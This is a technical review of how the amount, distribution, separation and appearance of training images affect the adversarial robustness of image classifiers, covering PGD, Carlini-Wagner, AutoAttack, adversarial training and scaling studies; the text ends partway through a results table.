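# How the Properties of Training Images Affect Adversarial Robustness

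## Adversarial attacks, measures of robustness and properties of a dataset

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". Developers train it on labelled images and judge it by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. A network with very high clean accuracy can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies them. Such inputs are easy to make for ordinary networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel value by 0.007. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, could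 invisibly alter a photograph to get any label they chose by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Most work on defences changes the network or its training. A smaller body of work studies the number of training images, their appearance and how typical they are of their class. Its results are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure robustness, so this section describes the attacks first.

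Three datasets recur throughout this report. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains large photographs in 1,000 classes. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually rescale these numbers from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, which is why fractions over 255 appear below.

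### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation is the list of changes, one per pixel value, that an attacker adds to an image. Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing one value from 0 to 1 produces a perturbation with a norm of 1 by both measures, which is smaller than the first in L2 but much larger in L-infinity.

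The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, and the figure means little unless both are stated. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such norm matches human perception perfectly. Researchers use these norms because they are easy to compute and already widely used.

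### PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows, for each pixel value, which direction would raise the loss. An attacker with full access to the network (the white-box setting, which both attacks here assume) can compute it and walk uphill. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size epsilon, a method known as the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many smaller steps, using projected gradient descent (PGD):

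x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings the image back inside the budget after each step. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a pixel value that starts at 100/255 may end anywhere from 92/255 to 108/255. If a step takes it to 110/255, the projection returns it to 108/255. Under an L2 budget, if the perturbation is longer than epsilon, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length epsilon. The attack starts from a random point inside the allowed region because different starts can lead to different peaks of the loss.

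Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is unproven. It has held up fairly well for the networks they trained, but it fails for some others.

Carlini and Wagner set no budget. Their attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change δ that causes an error:

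minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1

The first term is the size of the change. The second is a penalty, f, that is positive until the network scores the target class at least as high as every other class. They compute f from the logits, the raw class scores that a network produces before turning them into probabilities. It equals the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, or zero if that difference is negative. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the change is too small to cause an error; if c is too large, the attack distorts the image more than necessary. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. On their undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded every time, with a mean L2 distance of 0.33 when they picked the target class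 at random and 0.17 when they used the easiest one.

PGD yields an accuracy at a fixed budget, and C&W yields a distance to an error. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) call these error-rate-based and radius-based measures in *It Is All About Data*, their survey of research on data and robustness. Robust accuracy at a given epsilon is the share of correctly labelled images whose nearest error lies further away than epsilon, so it can be calculated from a full list of distances, one per image, but not from their mean. Suppose every image lies 0.5 from an error under model A, while under model B half lie at 0.1 and half at 0.9. The mean distances are equal, but at a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy is 100% for model A and 50% for model B. Two papers that use different measures can therefore rank the same models differently and both be correct.

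### A worked example

With a linear classifier one can do both measurements by hand. Take one that multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight of 0.01, adds up the products and a constant, and returns "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 lowers every value by that much. Each pixel value shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but the shifts all point the same way, and together they come to

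3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The classifier now labels any cat image with a score below 0.96 as a dog, provided that no pixel value was too close to zero to be lowered by the full amount. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, the score shifts by epsilon times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity size of the change to the image stays the same. If some weights were negative, the attacker would get the same result by raising the pixel values with negative weights and lowering the rest.

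Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, most of the shifts cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.017, about 1/55 of the change an attacker achieves. Adding noise to training images is therefore a poor substitute for attacking them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy MNIST images as a control, and these networks still misclassified at least 86% of the attacked images.

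A cat image with a score of 0.5 reaches the boundary when every pixel value falls by about 4.2/255, which is the score divided by the sum of the weights, 30.72. For a cat image with a score of 1.2, the distance is about 10/255. At a budget of 8/255, the first image can be misclassified and the second is still classified correctly, so robust accuracy on this pair is 50%. The mean distance is about 7/255. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a similar formula for any linear classifier, but its change is twice as large and moves the image past the boundary to a score of equal size and opposite sign.

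Goodfellow and colleagues believed that deep networks are vulnerable for much the same reason, because they behave almost linearly. Later evidence weakens this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart do not lie in the same linear region of a network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum above, which is exact for a linear model, is therefore only a rough approximation for a deep one.

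### How a weak attack inflates a result

Every attack gives an upper bound on robustness, because the errors it finds are real but a better attack might find more. A defence can therefore have a high measured robust accuracy just because it causes that particular attack to fail.

The classic case is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network assigns. In early tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that dividing the logits by a large constant during training, then dropping the constant afterwards, raised the logits' average total size from 5.8 to 482. This pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, and attacks that follow the gradient fail. The C&W attack, which works on the logits, still found an adversarial example for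 every image, although the mean L2 distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single major conference and found that seven relied on gradients that mislead an attack. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, sorts such gradients into those that are missing or incorrect, those scrambled by randomness in the defence, and those that explode or vanish in long chains of computation. Researchers began checking for five warning signs, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a defence can pass all five checks and still score well because of misleading gradients.

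Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two faults in PGD itself. Its step size is fixed, so results depend on how well the tester chose it. And its usual loss depends on the scale of the logits, so a network with very large logits can stall the attack without being any harder to fool. Their remedy is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with settings that nobody tunes:

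- PGD with a step size that adjusts itself, on the usual loss.
- The same attack on a new loss, which divides the gap between the leading logits by a second gap so that their scale cancels out.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One network had 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the four together, while its paper had reported 31.4%. These figures date from 2020, and Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. Still, quite a few claims about training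 images rest on a single untuned attack, and these deserve less trust than claims that have held up under AutoAttack.

### Adversarial training, TRADES and architectural defences

Standard training uses unaltered images only. Adversarial training uses images that the procedure attacks afresh as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

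The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, for each batch of images, the procedure runs a few steps of PGD against the current network and then updates the weights on the attacked images. Adversarial training therefore adapts the perturbations as the network changes, unlike adding a fixed set of altered images to the dataset. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that it is typically more than ten times slower than standard training.

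That paper introduced TRADES, the main variant. Zhang and colleagues begin by splitting robust error in two. Natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within epsilon of the decision boundary, where a small push will turn them. TRADES gives each part its own term:

minimise the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within the budget of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

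The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its attacked version, and can be computed on unlabelled images too. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% and robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%.

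They also give a toy example in which the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data. The inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width epsilon, labeled alternately 0 and 1. A classifier that learns the stripes perfectly has no natural error, but every point lies within epsilon of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts 1 is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its prediction, so its robust error is also 50%. No training method can make a model both accurate and robust at this perturbation budget, because the classes are too close together.

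The same paper shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack. One TRADES network kept 56.43% accuracy under PGD and 81.24% under an attack labelled C&W, both at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. AutoAttack later reduced its accuracy to 53.08%. True robust accuracy cannot exceed the lowest figure that any valid attack achieves, so the 81.24% reflects a weakness of the C&W attack as run. Similarly labelled results can also come from different procedures. Mądry and colleagues report a "CW" result obtained by running PGD with the C&W loss and a fixed budget, and the accuracy was one point higher than under ordinary PGD (46.8% against 45.8%).

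An architectural defence changes the network itself, for instance its width, depth or layer types, without changing the images. According to Mądry and colleagues, the basic reason for trying one is that a boundary that keeps every image at a safe distance is more complicated than one that only separates the classes, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

### Eight properties of a dataset

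Xiong and colleagues searched the leading machine-learning, vision, language and security venues in May 2023, screened 4,359 papers and kept 77 that relate properties of data to robustness. They group the findings under eight properties.

| Property | Meaning | Link to robustness in the surveyed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | How many training examples there are | Robust models need more than merely accurate ones |
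| Dimensionality | How many features describe each example | High dimensionality is undesirable and raises the number of samples needed |
| Distribution | The statistical shape of the data | Some shapes are inherently easier to learn robustly |
| Density | How closely examples of a class lie together | Dense classes go with high robust accuracy; adversarial examples are common in sparse regions |
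| Concentration | How fast a region of the data, such as the region of errors, grows when it expands a little in every direction | High concentration makes adversarial examples unavoidable |
| Separation | The distance between classes | Wide gaps force an attacker to make larger changes |
| Label quality | How correct and how fine the labels are | Wrong labels affect robust accuracy; finer classes may improve it |
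| Domain-specific | Traits of one kind of data, such as how rapidly pixel values vary across an image | A varied range in training guards against biases that an attacker can use |

The survey's eight categories do not include memorability, which is how reliably people recognise an image they have seen before. Researchers measure memorability on human viewers, whereas the categories describe the data.

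The evidence is less clear than this list of properties suggests. Xiong and colleagues note that most of the papers study one property at a time, although the properties are hard to change separately. For example, reducing the number of features also leaves fewer features to distinguish the classes. Much of the theory is based on simple artificial distributions, and some properties, such as separation, have no standard measure on a real dataset.

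### Training images and test images

People often confuse two questions about how images affect robustness. The first is how the training images shape the model. To answer it, an experimenter trains at least two networks that differ only in their training images, then attacks them all on the same test images. The second is why some test images are easier to attack than others under one fixed model. This requires only one network, and the experimenter compares test images, usually by their distance to an error.

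In the linear example, an image's distance to an error was its score divided by the sum of the weights. The training images determine the weights and the constant for every test image, while the test image supplies the pixel values that, with those weights, produce its score. The same distinction applies in a deep network, although the distance is harder to calculate.

Evidence about how a property of test images affects robustness does not settle how the same property affects training, or vice versa. If unusual-looking dogs in the test set lie close to the boundary, deleting unusual dogs from the training set would not necessarily make the network more robust. It might make the network less robust, since it would have even fewer of them to learn from. Some experiments change the training and test images together. If someone darkens every image in a dataset, retrains and finds lower robust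 accuracy, the cause could be a worse network or test images that now sit nearer the boundary of any network. Only an experiment that pairs dark training images with normal test images, and the reverse, can begin to separate these causes.

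## How the amount and distribution of training data limit robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, question whether datasets assembled to train accurate classifiers, such as CIFAR-10, contain enough images to train robust ones, as most work on defences assumes. They adversarially trained a network that resisted PGD on almost all of its CIFAR-10 training images but on only 47% of the test images, a gap of about 50 percentage points. Its clean accuracy on the test images was about 87%. On MNIST the gap was small, and robust accuracy was around 90%.

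A shortage of training images may be one cause of poor robustness. Schmidt and colleagues began by studying this on artificial data, where they could calculate how many examples a robust classifier needs.

### The Gaussian model

Each example in their model is a list of d numbers with a label y, either +1 or −1. An unknown vector θ is the average example of class +1, and −θ is the average example of class −1. Every coordinate also carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ:

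x = y · θ + σ · noise

The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, while σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). In high dimensions, the noise in each coordinate is therefore much larger than the signal, and a classifier can succeed only by combining weak evidence from many coordinates. The learner's only information about θ is n labelled examples.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single example is usually enough for 99% clean accuracy if σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4). A constant times ε²√d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy against L-infinity perturbations of size up to ε. They also prove that with fewer than a different constant times ε²√d / log d examples, no learning method has an expected robust accuracy much above 50%, the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

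The square root comes from how errors in the weights add up. The simplest learner multiplies each of n training examples by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of the score w · x. Each weight equals the true coordinate of θ plus an error of about σ/√n. On an unaltered input, these errors are independent of the input's noise, so they mostly cancel. The signal contributes about d to the score, and the leftover noise contributes about σ²√(d/n). Even with n = 1, the noise is smaller than the signal if σ is below d^(1/4).

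An attacker prevents the cancellation by moving every coordinate against the sign of its weight, as in the linear example of the previous section. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. When errors dominate the weights, this drop is roughly ε · d · σ/√n. To keep it below the signal d, n must exceed roughly ε²σ², where σ² is proportional to √d.

The proof that no other method can do much better starts from the best guess at θ given n examples, which is the average above, shrunk towards zero. If every coordinate of this guess is smaller than ε, an attacker with no access to the classifier can subtract the guess from each example of class +1 and add it to each example of class −1. Given what the learner knows, the two classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so any classifier is wrong about half the time. The logarithm appears because all d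 coordinates of the guess must be below ε at once, and the largest of d normal variables grows like √(2 log d).

### What the theorem gives for 3,072 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of that dimension is about 55. The theorem describes how the data requirement grows with dimension, but leaves out a factor of ε², a logarithm and two constants, so it does not show that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs 55 times as many images as a standard one.

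Schmidt and colleagues give explicit values in their appendix. For noise σ of at most d^(1/4)/32 and budgets ε up to 1/4, 64ε²√d examples are sufficient, or about 222 at ε = 1/4. For budgets below about 0.034, one example is enough. At least ε²σ² / (8 log d) examples are necessary, where log d is about 8. Even with σ as high as d^(1/4), or 7.4, this is only about 0.05 of an example at ε = 1/4, so the bound imposes no restriction. With the same choices of σ and ε, it exceeds one example only above about 3.8 million dimensions.

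In a direct calculation for the averaging learner, with 3,072 dimensions and a noise level of about 4.8, one example produces 99% clean accuracy but only about 50% robust accuracy at a budget of 1/4. Averaging five examples raises the robust accuracy to about 99%, so robustness takes about five times as much data here. These budgets are not on the scale of pixel values, since the class averages differ by about 2 in each coordinate.

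Real images may not behave like this. Schmidt and colleagues point out that they may be less noisy than the model assumes, and that a learner may have prior knowledge of the classes. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, already build in some such knowledge.

### Why nearly black-and-white images need fewer examples

MNIST digits are almost entirely black or white. To imitate them, Schmidt and colleagues use a Bernoulli model in which every pixel is +1 or −1. Each class has a fixed pattern, the two patterns are opposites, and each pixel of an example matches its class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. With 3,072 pixels, one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy if each pixel matches about 67% of the time.

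On this data, the number of examples a linear classifier needs for robustness again grows roughly as √d at the relevant attack budgets. At budgets above 3τ (about 0.5 here), every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it gets. Adding a nonlinear first step, which rounds each pixel to +1 if it is zero or higher and to −1 otherwise, removes the problem. No change smaller than 1 can push a pixel across zero, so rounding restores the original image exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has the same accuracy with or without the attack.

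Rounding cannot help with the Gaussian model because its values vary continuously and leave no empty gap around zero. The two models need equally little data for clean accuracy, so clean accuracy alone does not indicate how much data robustness will require.

### Experiments with smaller training sets

Schmidt and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with more than 600,000 training images. Each subset had balanced classes, and each larger subset contained the smaller ones. They trained networks at several perturbation budgets, attacked them with 20-step PGD, and reported the best result for each combination of training-set size and test budget.

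On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. SVHN is the most informative case because it is large enough for both curves to flatten, and clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 had too few images for robust accuracy to level off, so the experiment cannot show where it would have stopped rising.

They also tested the rounding idea by replacing a network's first layer with two fixed filters that flatten part of the brightness range. On MNIST, networks with these filters needed far fewer training images to reach the same robust accuracy. Even with standard training, they were nearly as robust as the best networks then known at a budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference.

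These experiments change only the number of training images and keep the test set fixed, so they directly test the effect of the amount of data. Their main weakness is that Schmidt and colleagues relied on PGD as their only attack, two years before AutoAttack was released. This matters most for the filters, because their flat stretches have a gradient of zero, which can stall PGD.

### When more data hurts

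*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) describes cases in which more training examples increase an adversarially trained model's loss on unaltered test data, so the result concerns clean performance.

Their clearest example is deliberately artificial. Points stand in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a cut-off height for each column and labels everything above it positive. It leaves the cut-off at zero in columns with no training data, which classifies both points correctly. If the training set includes a column's positive point and the attack budget is larger than 2μ, the learner must lower the cut-off below −μ to protect that point, and it then misclassifies the negative point. Each newly sampled column therefore adds an error, so expected clean error rises with every extra example.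 At budgets below 2μ, clean error is zero regardless of the amount of data.

Min and colleagues also analyse Gaussian data and find that the effect of more data depends on the attacker's strength. More data always helps against a weak attacker. Loss eventually rises with every added example against a strong attacker, whose budget is at least as large as the class signal. For attackers between these two, loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added.

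The proof for the middle regime uses an incorrect formula for the trained weight, W · sign(u − ε · sign(u)), where W is the largest weight allowed and u is the average of label times input. Min and colleagues take the formula from a companion paper, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), which they cite for a proof that extra data can widen the gap between robust and standard models. With u = 0.5, ε = 1 and W = 1, the formula gives a weight of −1 and an attacked training loss of 1.5. A weight of zero gives a loss of zero, so the formula does not give the minimum. When the weight is corrected to zero wherever u is smaller in magnitude than ε, the rise in loss in the middle regime disappears, but a strong attacker still makes loss rise with more data because the model ends up ignoring its input.

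Simulations still give some support for a middle regime, in which error first rises and then falls as training data accumulates. With a class signal of 1, this happened for perturbation budgets between 0.7 and 1.0 when the simulations counted misclassifications instead of using the proof's linear loss. But none of this work involves images or deep networks, and more data increases error only when the budget is comparable to the distance between the classes.

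Min and colleagues suggest that the spacing of the data also matters, but the difference they found in a regression experiment may be due entirely to the size of the inputs. More data began to hurt at a budget between 0.6 and 0.8 for normally distributed inputs, and between 4 and 7 for whole-number inputs, which were at least 1 apart. The whole numbers averaged 6, while the normal inputs were typically about 0.8 in size, so the two thresholds are about the same relative to the size of the inputs.

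### Concentration of measure

In the Gaussian model, a robust classifier exists, but finding it takes a lot of data. A more pessimistic argument is that for some distributions, no classifier that makes any errors can be robust, even with unlimited data. This argument relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional data to lie close to any region that contains a substantial fraction of it.

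If data follow a standard normal distribution, at least half of all points lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 of any region that contains 1% of the probability, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. This holds for any shape of region and any number of dimensions. If the region is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, the classifier has 99% clean accuracy but at most 50% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2.33, whatever its architecture or training set. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical point is about 55 from the centre, so a perturbation of 2.33 is only about 4% of that distance.

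The argument requires that the classifier make some errors, because an empty error region cannot grow, and that the data be concentrated like normally distributed data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi derived similar limits for any classifier, assuming that images come from a smooth generator with simple random inputs.

Schmidt and colleagues object that such limits apply equally to human vision, so they cannot explain why people still recognise images that fool a network. The limits also do not involve the training data, whereas the CIFAR-10 network above was robust on its training images and failed on new ones. Finally, MNIST has good generators, yet it also has successful defences. These objections suggest that some other obstacle stops current networks well before they reach the limits, although they do not refute the mathematics.

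### Measured distances between classes

In Zhang and colleagues' striped example, the classes were too close together for any classifier to be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked four datasets for this problem by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The distances below are L-infinity norms, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

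| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with conflicting labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar faults.

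The last column matters because of a theorem in the same paper. If all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and withstands every change smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. A dog image starts at distance zero from the dogs and at least 2r from every other class, so after a change smaller than r it is still closest to the dogs. In all four datasets, r exceeds the usual budget. Yang and colleagues add that other researchers' lower bounds on the robust error of any classifier on standard datasets are zero at typical budgets.

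This is good evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the benchmark images themselves. It is weaker evidence about the distribution they come from, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, since a larger sample might include dogs that look much more like cats. It also provides little evidence about how hard such a classifier is to learn, because constructing the theorem's classifier requires every possible member of each class, which a finite training set cannot supply.

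In the Gaussian model, examples from different classes can be far apart even when there are too few examples to train a robust classifier. At the noise level used earlier, two random examples differ by about 25 in at least one of their 3,072 coordinates, a hundred times the budget of 1/4. By the measure Yang and colleagues used for real images, the classes would look extremely well separated. But they overlap slightly, and the classifier trained on one example still fails on about half of the attacked inputs.

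The results of Yang and colleagues fit this reading. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also lost about 50 percentage points of robust accuracy between training and test images. They then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to improve its performance on new data. With no extra images, dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES networks from 54.4% to 62.4% on SVHN and from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10. It did not help plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy went from 43.5% to 43.1%. Part of the apparent shortage of data is thus a failure to use the available data well. All these figures come from a ten-step PGD attack, and a second attack led to similar conclusions.

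### Models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images

The experiments so far use small images, and at most a few hundred thousand of them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested ImageNet classification in 36 existing models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to about 22 billion images. Nine models had supervised training, which uses labels. Sixteen, including the CLIP and SigLIP families, had contrastive training, which matches images with their captions. The researchers classed the remaining eleven, including the DINOv2 family, as self-supervised, a method that mostly learns from images alone.

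They applied six kinds of change to the test images:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- a semi-transparent overlay of circles, at four strengths;
- overlays of nested polygons in various arrangements;
- the main object cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background;
- ImageNet-C, a standard set of 19 corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects, at five strengths;
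- ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects.

Zimmerli and colleagues call these image changes black-box attacks because they require no access to the model, but they are not adversarial examples in the sense used in this report. Many are large and obvious, no perturbation budget limits them, and they are not chosen to fool a particular model. The study includes no PGD, C&W or AutoAttack results and leaves gradient-based attacks to future work. Its findings may not hold for small worst-case perturbations.

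The outcome measure is the attack success rate, the share of initially correct images that a model gets wrong after the change. ImageNet-R has no unaltered originals, so there the rate is an estimate based on ordinary photographs of the same classes. In a check on other attacks, this method gave rates about 3 percentage points too low on average. Averaged over the six categories, the success rate followed a logarithmic law:

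attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log10(number of training images)

Each tenfold increase in data is thus associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points. The fitted rate falls from 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion, about 18,000 times as many. The slope is much steeper for model size, at 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

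Larger models usually have larger training sets, and in this sample the correlation between the two is 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together:

attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log10(images) − 12.53 · log10(parameters)

When model size stays constant, the same 18,000-fold increase in data lowers the rate by only about 2 points. The researchers consider both laws useful because in practice nobody trains a huge model on a small dataset.

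Individual models deviate far from the law for data. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million curated images. Two SigLIP models came close but used about 155 times as much data. Swinv2-L, a supervised model trained on 14 million images, reached 16.8%. Most CLIP models did worse than the size of their datasets would predict, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of image–text pairs collected from the web. Average success rates were 27.9% for contrastive models, 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for supervised models, with wide overlap between the groups. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude from these patterns that curation and model size matter more than the training paradigm.

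In a smaller test, six people classified images under one of the hardest overlays. Each scored above 93% at every strength, so the objects were still recognisable. At the heaviest strength, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right. Another small test gave ResNet50, an older and smaller network, further training with overlays on half its images. The network became much more robust to overlays with new shapes, but not to overlays with new colours.

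### Can a comparison of existing models separate the causes?

A comparison of existing models is limited to the combinations of training paradigm and data size that developers have built. The nine supervised models were trained on at most 14 million images each, and the sixteen contrastive models on at least 400 million. A difference between these paradigms could just as well come from the amount of data, and similar averages could hide two effects that offset each other. The claim that the paradigm matters little is therefore weakly supported.

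The effect of curation is also unclear, because all four DINOv2 models were trained on the same 142 million curated images. Separating the choice of images from the rest of the DINOv2 method would require a DINOv2 model trained on the same number of uncurated images, which the sample does not include.

The joint law for data and model size also assumes that everything else averages out, which is probably false because the largest datasets here come from the web. Comparing pairs of models with similar designs provides a check. Two CLIP models of the same size used MetaCLIP datasets of 400 million and 2.5 billion images, and the success rate fell from 27.1% to 24.3%. That is about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, close to the simple law and well above the 0.46 of the joint one. One version of BEiTv2 used 1.2 million images in its final training and had a rate of 25.4%, while another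 started its final training with a broader set of 14 million and had a rate of 20.1%. Both comparisons are imperfect, since the CLIP models differ slightly in design and the second BEiTv2 model had an extra stage of training, but they suggest that the joint law understates the benefit of data.

Another pair of CLIP models shows that training images can be better for one kind of robustness and worse for another. One model was trained on DFN-2B, a dataset of 2 billion images filtered for quality, and the other on 400 million MetaCLIP images. The DFN-2B model was more robust to shifts in hue (attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the MetaCLIP model) but less robust to the heaviest circle overlay (87.7%, compared with 83.0%). Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects, although they did not examine the dataset.

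An experimenter could separate these causes by training one network design on random subsets of a single collection to measure the effect of quantity, and on filtered and unfiltered subsets of equal size to measure the effect of curation. Schmidt and colleagues ran the quantity experiment on small images, using PGD attacks. The 36-model comparison covers far more data, but it lacks that control and doesn't use an attack like PGD.

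## Changing the brightness, contrast, size or subject of the images

The appearance of training images is harder to vary in isolation than their number, because most changes to an image also make it easier or harder to classify. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) looked for changes that leave clean accuracy nearly unchanged. They altered every image in MNIST and CIFAR-10, trained new networks on the altered training images and attacked those networks on the altered test images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy after adversarial training ranged from 33% to 80%.

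Clean and robust accuracy need not move together. If every image is recoded in a way that a computer can exactly reverse, the best possible classifier is as accurate as before, since it can undo the recoding first, but its robustness may be completely different. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with inputs whose values are random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the label depends only on whether the first value is above 1/2. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 succeeds only if the first value is within 8/255 of 1/2, which is true of 6% of inputs. Now suppose a recoding makes the label depend on whether all 3,072 values add up to more than 1,536. The sum typically differs from 1,536 by about 16, and the same attacker can shift it by about 96, so almost every input is vulnerable.

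### Smoothing and saturation

To see whether nearly black-and-white pixels help explain why networks are more robust on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues made MNIST less black-and-white and CIFAR-10 more so. They smoothed the digits with this rule, which they applied to each pixel:

smoothed x = max( x, average of x over an s × s square )

The strokes stay white and gain a grey border. For CIFAR-10 they used saturation:

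saturated x = 1/2 + 1/2 · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At level p = 2 the image does not change. Higher levels push every value towards 0 or 1, and lower levels pull it towards 1/2. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.83 at level 8. At an infinite level it becomes 1, and the image is fully binarised, with every colour value either 0 or 1.

The attack was PGD, with 40 steps and a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and ten steps and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

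| Images | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed, s = 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, smoothed, s = 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
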